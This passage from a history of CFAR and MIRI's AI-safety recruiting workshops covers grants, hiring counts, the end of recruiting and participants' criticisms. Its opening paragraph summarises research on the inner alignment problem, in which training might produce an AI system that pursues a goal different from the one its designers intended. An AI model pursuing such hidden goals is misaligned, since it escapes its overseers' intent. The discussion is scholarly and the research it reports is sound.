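The paper is about what happens if training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Its goal may differ from the one its designers trained it on. Soares had given evolution as an example of this going wrong. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but the people it produced care about other things and use birth control. Hubinger and his coauthors used the term "inner alignment problem" for the task of making the two goals match. They called their work speculative and wrote that the problem wouldn't matter if training rarely produced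 such systems.

Garrabrant, one of the paper's five authors, thought it as important an explanation of the difficulties of alignment as MIRI's own long introduction to embedded agency. Hubinger joined MIRI's staff in 2019, but like Garrabrant in 2015, he already knew MIRI before the program, having started an internship there. The program seems to have given him the problem and some of the people to work on it with.

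The 2019 edition ran from 9 to 24 August in Bodega Bay, with visits from Christiano and Critch. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) called it "very successful" and highlighted several posts from that year's writing day, including one by John Wentworth about logical induction.

### Twelve graduates and 66 researchers

From 2018, CFAR spent about a third of its staff time on the AIRCS workshops. These workshops and the summer program made up about half of CFAR's workshop output over two years, whereas only about one in nine of its earlier programs had focused on AI.

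By the end of 2019, 12 AIRCS graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and CFAR believed the workshops had played "a non-trivial causal role" in nine of those cases. MIRI had hired six, and others had gone to OpenAI's alignment team, the nonprofit Ought, or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Three of the 12 had already left, two of them because their internships had ended. If there were eight or nine workshops a year with about 15 people each, about 250 people had attended by then, and about one in 20 had found this kind of work.

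A workshop could play a "non-trivial" role without making a big difference. In a newsletter that August, CFAR (2019) had counted eight AIRCS alumni in new full-time safety jobs, and roughly half of them said the workshops had played a substantial role. The two figures cover different groups, since the December one includes internships, and CFAR itself judged the nine cases in the December figure. But the August figure is probably the better guide to how often a workshop made a big difference.

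CFAR also counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, CHAI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI, of whom 38 (58%) had attended some kind of workshop. It thought workshops had played a non-trivial causal role in at least 15 of the 66 careers (23%).

The 58% is an impressive sign of how well CFAR knew the field, but it greatly overstates CFAR's effect. It covers every kind of workshop, including mainline ones, and people who were already alignment researchers had plenty of reasons to attend. MIRI's staff helped to run AIRCS, and CFAR had held a workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute for members of a research program there. The workshops can't explain why people who were already researchers entered the field. Even those who attended before becoming researchers may have come because they were already planning a career in alignment, as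 CFAR's 2017 study had found with many of its successes.

The 23% also doesn't mean that CFAR added 15 researchers to the field. If CFAR raised each person's chance of entering the field by 30 percentage points, the gain LaVictoire had guessed for himself, the expected gain would be 15 × 0.3, or four to five researchers. It would be smaller if their employers could have hired someone nearly as good instead. CFAR promised to give more details of its estimates later and admitted that neither its staff nor its participants were good at predicting what would have happened without it.

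The estimate may also be too low. CFAR said "at least" 15, and it counted only people at five organisations, which leaves out Ought and anyone working independently. It expected some AIRCS alumni to enter the field later, since earlier programs had often taken a couple of years to show results. The progress report includes a guess that about half of CFAR's impact came from things other than career changes, such as better reasoning about catastrophic risks, technical education and useful friendships, but CFAR had little evidence of these effects. It also didn't estimate what participants would have achieved in the careers they gave up, or whether the workshops had put anyone off.

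MIRI nearly met its hiring target. By December 2019 the research team had grown by eight, including one person on a six-month trial, and a ninth was due to start in February, bringing the total to 20. If the six AIRCS graduates all joined the research team, they made up most of that growth. MIRI hoped to add about ten more people by the end of 2021.

It was much harder to tell whether the new staff were making AI safer. Soares reported steady progress in 2019 but said it had been slower than he expected, and that he was disappointed by how much time he had spent sorting out his own confusions. Most of the work was private, so outsiders couldn't judge it. CFAR acknowledged that its impact had disproportionately benefited MIRI, and told donors who thought MIRI's research had little value to lower their estimate of CFAR's impact.

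The workshops were also hard on CFAR's staff, who typically spent about a third of their workdays at workshops and worked nearly all their waking hours while there. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left CFAR by then, five said burnout was a substantial reason. Those who remained had little time to improve what they taught or find out whether it worked.

### Who paid

Most of the grant money was general support, which MIRI and CFAR could spend on any of their work, and very little was earmarked for recruiting. The two main institutional funders in the table are Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for projects meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects.

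| Funder | Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | January 2018 | CFAR | $1,000,000 over two years | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | MIRI | $150,000 | Retraining programmers and other technical people for AI safety |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2018 | MIRI | $489,000 | Mainly organisational efficiency and staff productivity |
| Open Philanthropy | February 2019, increased that November | MIRI | $2,652,500 over two years | General support, with the summer program and workshops among the planned activities |
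| Long-Term Future Fund | March 2019 | CFAR | $150,000 | Unrestricted |
| Long-Term Future Fund | March 2019 | MIRI | $50,000 | Unrestricted |
| Open Philanthropy | 2020 | CFAR | $375,000 | General support, as an "exit grant" |
| Open Philanthropy | 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 | General support |

These grants add up to about $12.6 million, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy. Most of MIRI's budget went on salaries, so this total is not the cost of AIRCS and the summer program. The only grant restricted to training people was Open Philanthropy's $150,000 for retraining, which was meant to let programmers and others with technical skills leave their jobs and spend three to six months preparing for work on AI safety. Shlegeris picked the recipients, and MIRI had made two awards by September 2018.

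Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) comes closest to connecting general support with recruiting. It lists a summer fellows program, workshops for computer scientists and internships among MIRI's planned activities, alongside alignment research. But Open Philanthropy didn't assign a sum to any of them. A committee set the grant's size by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy said its view of the pros and cons of funding MIRI was much the same as before.

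Open Philanthropy was more specific about what it wanted from CFAR. When it renewed its support in January 2018, it said that CFAR had largely met the goals for organisational improvement attached to the 2016 grant. It said it would judge the new grant mainly on whether CFAR provided adequate evidence that its programs improved people's careers. CFAR's counts of graduates and researchers were evidence of this kind, although CFAR openly acknowledged that its estimates of cause and effect were weak.

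The Long-Term Future Fund had more doubts about CFAR. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, described them in the fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report. He wrote that all of CFAR's founding staff had left or seemed less involved, though after talking to Salamon he was unsure whether this was true of her. He also thought that CFAR was struggling to attract talented people, and that its current staff cared less about finding out what is true and more about personal productivity than the founders had. Habryka disclosed a conflict of interest. He ran the website LessWrong, which received operational support from CFAR, and this technically made him a CFAR employee.

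Habryka recommended the $150,000 anyway, partly because he feared that CFAR would otherwise have to lay off many of its staff. CFAR had skipped its fundraiser the previous autumn while it investigated mistakes involving a panel it had set up to handle community disputes. Habryka liked the programmer workshops and expected MIRI to pay for them whatever the fund did, but they depended on CFAR's instructors, so a grant to CFAR could still help them. He recommended only $50,000 for MIRI because its finances were already solid.

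In the next round the Long-Term Future Fund recommended another $150,000 for CFAR, but its *August 2019* (2019) grant report lists this among the grants it did not pay. A private donor provided the money instead. CFAR's application described AIRCS and the summer program as workshops designed specifically to recruit for AI safety organisations, but neither the donation nor the fund's earlier grant was limited to them. The application also listed 24 graduates of CFAR's programs who went on to work on AI safety, 16 of them at MIRI.

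That December CFAR told donors that it had about 12 months of funding left. It was not in urgent trouble, but uncertainty about its long-term institutional funding made planning harder and meant that staff spent more time raising money. CFAR also had considerably fewer staff than in 2017 and 2018.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $375,000 to cover about one more year, and called it an "exit grant". The previous grant had averaged $500,000 a year. Open Philanthropy repeated its reasons for being interested in CFAR's workshops but didn't say why it was ending its funding, or whether CFAR had passed the test Open Philanthropy set in 2018. Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI in 2020 was nearly three times as large as the one in 2019.

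## 2020 to 2026: why the recruiting stopped and how it is judged now

MIRI and CFAR held their last AIRCS workshops in late 2019 and early 2020. They had planned ten for 2020, but the pandemic ruled out housing 15 strangers together, and in March MIRI moved most of its operations to more rural areas. The workshops didn't resume after vaccines arrived the next year. In October 2021 Salamon said this was mainly because MIRI had discontinued the research programs it had been hiring for, rather than because of the pandemic. She said MIRI had paid the direct expenses of AIRCS and lent it researchers because it needed to staff those programs.

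### The research MIRI was hiring for

MIRI had originally wanted programmers for these projects, which included its search for an alternative to gradient descent. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the work he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought alignment research had to succeed before someone built the first general AI systems, so a slow project was worth dropping even if it might have worked eventually.

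A year earlier, MIRI had hoped to add about ten people by the end of 2021. Now some staff were leaving because the work that particularly suited them was ending, while others stayed to try to rescue it. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said only that MIRI was "scaling back" these projects. Ten months later, Salamon described them as "discontinued".

The recruiting doesn't seem to have stopped for lack of money. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It spent about $1 million more than that, partly on relocating staff, yet chose not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter because it wanted to wait until it had firmer plans to show donors.

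All this explains the end of AIRCS better than the end of the summer program. MSFP mostly taught mathematics, and MIRI continued its work on agent foundations. MIRI considered Garrabrant's new mathematical model of agency one of the two most interesting pieces of public work in 2020, and Garrabrant had come to MIRI through the first summer program. MIRI had been considering a shorter program for 2020, but the August 2019 program was the last. Neither organisation appears to have announced or explained the program's end. The pandemic probably ruled out the summer of 2020, and by the summer of 2021 MIRI was rethinking its strategy and CFAR was doing very little for outsiders.

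MIRI later lost much of its reason to look for researchers. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI moved its main effort to policy and public communication. The summer program was based on the hope that a few more good mathematicians could make a difference in time, which MIRI now thought improbable.

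### Was CFAR a funnel for MIRI?

Salamon gave this explanation during a long online argument about the two organisations. One commenter had guessed that CFAR was by then about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI. Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. Another reader was confused, because others in the discussion had been agreeing that CFAR and MIRI were completely different organisations.

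Duncan Sabien, formerly CFAR's curriculum director, answered that from 2015 to 2018 CFAR was mostly not a funnel, whether judged by its total effort, its programs or what it taught. It did run a few programs to steer people towards MIRI, including MSFP, and its staff watched for people at ordinary workshops who might be interested. He said this changed from 2018 to 2020, when AIRCS, which some CFAR staff had started as a more or less independent project, grew into one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. Sabien was leaving as this happened and invited those who stayed to correct him.

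CFAR's own figures fit his account fairly well, since AI programs grew from a small share of its workshops to about half once AIRCS began. But the guess of 60% looks somewhat high, especially because AIRCS took only a third of staff time.

Salamon (2025), in *What's going on at CFAR?*, wrote that a large majority of CFAR's donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI and, to a lesser extent, for other AI safety work, or because they thought CFAR would help in some other way. Someone who paid for a mainline workshop in 2016 could still have heard little about MIRI all week.

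### Four days of being assessed

AIRCS assessed people for jobs while encouraging them to talk about their lives. A participant called Arthur, who had hoped to work at MIRI, described this in *AIRCS Workshop*, an essay on how he failed to be recruited. He thought the organisers should warn job candidates that parts of the workshop would be awkward for them. For example, on the last night the recruiter sat by a fire with staff and participants and, as Arthur remembered it, talked about loving the job because it led to working with extremely interesting people.

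MIRI didn't tell Arthur its decision while he was there. He supposed that organisers would rather not reject a stranger who was still in their building. The recruiter replied that this hadn't been a worry and that the decision had to wait for a talk with colleagues. The recruiter also believed that candidates were warned about the awkwardness, and was somewhat surprised that Arthur hadn't expected it.

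His other complaint matters more for the recruiting strategy. Arthur said he wasn't convinced that the risk from AI was as high as the staff thought, and a MIRI staff member told him that his questions meant he didn't really understand the risks. A reader who had been to CFAR's 2016 workshop for machine learning researchers thought the questions showed that he did understand them, and recalled leaving that workshop similarly confused. Arthur may have been wrong about the risk, and this is one unsuccessful candidate's account of a series that about 250 people attended. But MIRI was looking for people who could make progress on questions nobody knew how to answer, and it risked losing some of them by treating doubts as misunderstanding.

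The subject came up again when Salamon (2025) announced in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that CFAR would resume its workshops. In the discussion that followed, a former AIRCS organiser described the AIRCS workshops as part of an extended job interview, in which staff and participants assessed each other and participants to some extent absorbed the culture of MIRI and the rationality community. Yet about a quarter of the content was Circling, a group exercise in which people talk about what they are feeling towards one another as it happens. The former organiser recalled that it could feel callous to spend days in deep personal conversation with someone and then decide fairly quickly, in a staff meeting, to reject them.

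The staff knew about this tension and discussed it at the time, and the former organiser thought they had handled it well overall. Most participants had a good experience, whether or not MIRI hired them. The others mostly felt they had wasted their time, and the organiser knew of nobody whom the staff had exploited or treated badly.

The organiser's main defence was that AIRCS had been "explicitly" a recruitment program. According to the organiser, the website said so, and all or most participants had a technical interview before they were invited. The evidence that AIRCS was open about recruiting is mixed. A version of MIRI's workshop page with a note from 2023 gives the workshops' goal as providing a gathering place for discussion and introducing some thinking tools. It doesn't mention hiring, though earlier versions may have. When Arthur's essay appeared, a commenter from the organisers'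 side had insisted that AIRCS was "not entirely" a recruiting program for MIRI.

A technical interview strongly suggests that someone is being recruited, and Arthur certainly knew that he was a candidate. He complained of discomfort and bad manners rather than deception. It is harder to tell how well the others understood their position, particularly those who came mainly to learn about AI risk and ended up discussing their private lives with people who were also judging them.

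### Sabien's charge

In the same 2025 discussion, Sabien made a broader accusation about CFAR's workshops in general. He wrote that he had seen firsthand that certain CFAR staff had agendas, often unstated and not only about AI, that could make a participant's best interests their second or third priority, or lower. He thought more than 95% of participants had no problem with this, but he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending the new workshops because some of the same people were running them.

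Readers asked Sabien for details. One pointed out that a vague charge from a former insider could count against CFAR for years, because nobody can answer an objection that hasn't been stated. Sabien said he was being as specific as he could under constraints he wished weren't there.

Salamon denied the charge, saying that she had always felt a duty of care and that when she had an agenda relevant to her dealings with a participant, such as recruiting for AI safety, she "generally" told them. When someone objected that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased than people who don't, she allowed that this might be true. But she said she had harmed some people by trying to engage with parts of their minds that weren't ready for outside pressure. Most of them had a strong urge to be relevant to AI safety, including some who felt that their lives wouldn't matter unless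 they kept working at CFAR or MIRI. Few were mainline participants.

Without details, outsiders can't tell whether staff hid their motives. But Salamon's own account supports part of what Sabien wrote. In her fundraising appeal at the end of 2025, she recalled being scared about AI risk all the time, including at workshops. The participants she thought most worth her attention were mostly those who had the mathematical or programming ability for AI safety work and thought "in MIRI-ish ways", and those who were likely to donate, organise alumni or spread the culture. She said she was too tired to care much about people with unfamiliar skills who might have broadened her outlook. By her account, then, recruiting and fundraising affected how she treated people who had come to learn about rationality, though she didn't admit to concealing anything. She also thought that she and other leaders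 had made the alumni community narrower, much as a critic had feared in 2016.

Another alumnus described a harm that CFAR's counts of changed careers had left out. A workshop about ten years earlier had finally got this person to start studying how to help make AI systems more powerful. The alumnus now considered this a bad result, and worried that most ways of making people more effective end up helping the least cautious AI researchers.

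### "The sand is lava"

In 2020, Salamon changed her mind about her work. Her own criticism is mainly about what CFAR did to groups. In *Narrative Syncing*, she defined narrative syncing as saying something mainly to get people to think or talk about a subject in the same way. A child who announces that "the sand is lava; if you touch it you die" is setting the rules of a game, and nobody takes it for a false prediction. "It will probably rain tomorrow" is a claim about the world that could turn out wrong. Both kinds of sentence are useful, but mistaking one for the other can mislead a listener.

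Her main example, from AIRCS, is Alec, a composite of several real participants, who asked which careers would help with AI risk. If Salamon answered honestly that she was unsure and that no career was guaranteed to help, Alec became frustrated and asked why he had signed up. If she told him to study machine learning and apply to safety organisations, he was satisfied, but she felt "vaguely dirty" afterwards. She later decided that he had wanted to know which careers would make MIRI and the people around it accept him as a real member of the group, rather than which ones would reduce the risk.

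She thought this confusion did harm in two ways. Alec might plan his career around a rule for membership, mistaking it for an expert's judgement of what would reduce the risk. And people are less likely to voice disagreement on a factual question once everyone in the group is supposed to give the same answer.

In 2016 Salamon promised that CFAR would teach people to think and wouldn't promote its own views on AI. Alec shows why that was difficult at a recruiting workshop. She tried to tell participants that she didn't know the answer, but she also had some say over who belonged to the community and which ideas it took seriously, so they had reason to treat her guesses as instructions. Salamon wrote in 2025 that she had relied too much on getting many people to "sync up", at CFAR and in recruiting for MIRI, and that some of this was predictably useless.

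In the essay, Salamon reconstructed what other people wanted, based partly on their expressions, and she said that others had hardly checked the idea. One alumnus did reach a similar conclusion. Salamon calls him Tsvi, almost certainly Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who attended the first summer program and then worked with MIRI. He wrote that CFAR's earlier work had often been very helpful, to him included, but had "not infrequently" damaged people's thinking for reasons to do with groups. He thought CFAR, and perhaps Salamon in particular, hadn't done nearly enough to treat newcomers as authors of the group's story. He doubted that small fixes would solve this, and Salamon thought he was still mostly pessimistic about her new plans.

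### CFAR without the recruiting

According to the EA Forum, by June 2022 CFAR had received more than $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and more than $300,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. CFAR ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, then held no mainline workshops for three years. It started again with a pilot in California in November 2025 and scheduled a second near Austin, Texas, for January 2026.

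The format is similar to that of the old workshops, which supplied about two thirds of the material. About 25 participants stay together for four and a half days. Salamon, now CFAR's executive director, wrote that CFAR no longer chooses its activities in order to recruit for AI safety or persuade anyone to act on AI. She wants participants to come because the subject interests them, and to keep using the techniques only if they see some benefit for themselves. Many staff used to work more than 60 hours a week. The instructors now all work very part-time for hourly pay, partly so that neither their income nor their sense of purpose depends on CFAR's survival.

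When CFAR gave up recruiting, it also lost its main argument for donations. It now charges participants between $2,000 and $5,000 depending on income, compared with a standard $3,900 from 2012 to 2020, and Salamon expected these fees to roughly cover its costs. They didn't cover the first pilot, which lost about $28,400. A workshop with 25 people paying full price would make money, but smaller groups and financial aid can easily cause a loss. For its 2026 forecast, CFAR assumed four workshops with results much like November's.

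| Item | Expected net cost in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Four mainline workshops | About $130,600 |
| General administration | About $72,000 |
| The house in Bodega Bay, after rental income and savings on CFAR's own events | $20,000 to $50,000 |
| Developing new material | About $25,000 |

These items come to roughly $250,000 to $280,000. At the end of 2025 CFAR had about $129,000, enough for four months, and it was trying to raise between $125,000 and $200,000. It expected some of this from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, probably as matching funds, and hoped for the rest from individuals who liked what it was doing. Salamon was wary of gifts from effective altruists who wanted a proven way to turn money into lives saved, because CFAR couldn't offer them that.

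CFAR could also sell the Bodega Bay house, where it had held the AIRCS workshops, and use the proceeds to fund itself for a few years. Salamon didn't want to, since she loved the place and hoped that rentals and CFAR's own events would eventually cover its costs. She guessed that CFAR would survive. If it couldn't support itself in its new form, she planned to close it rather than return to the old form.
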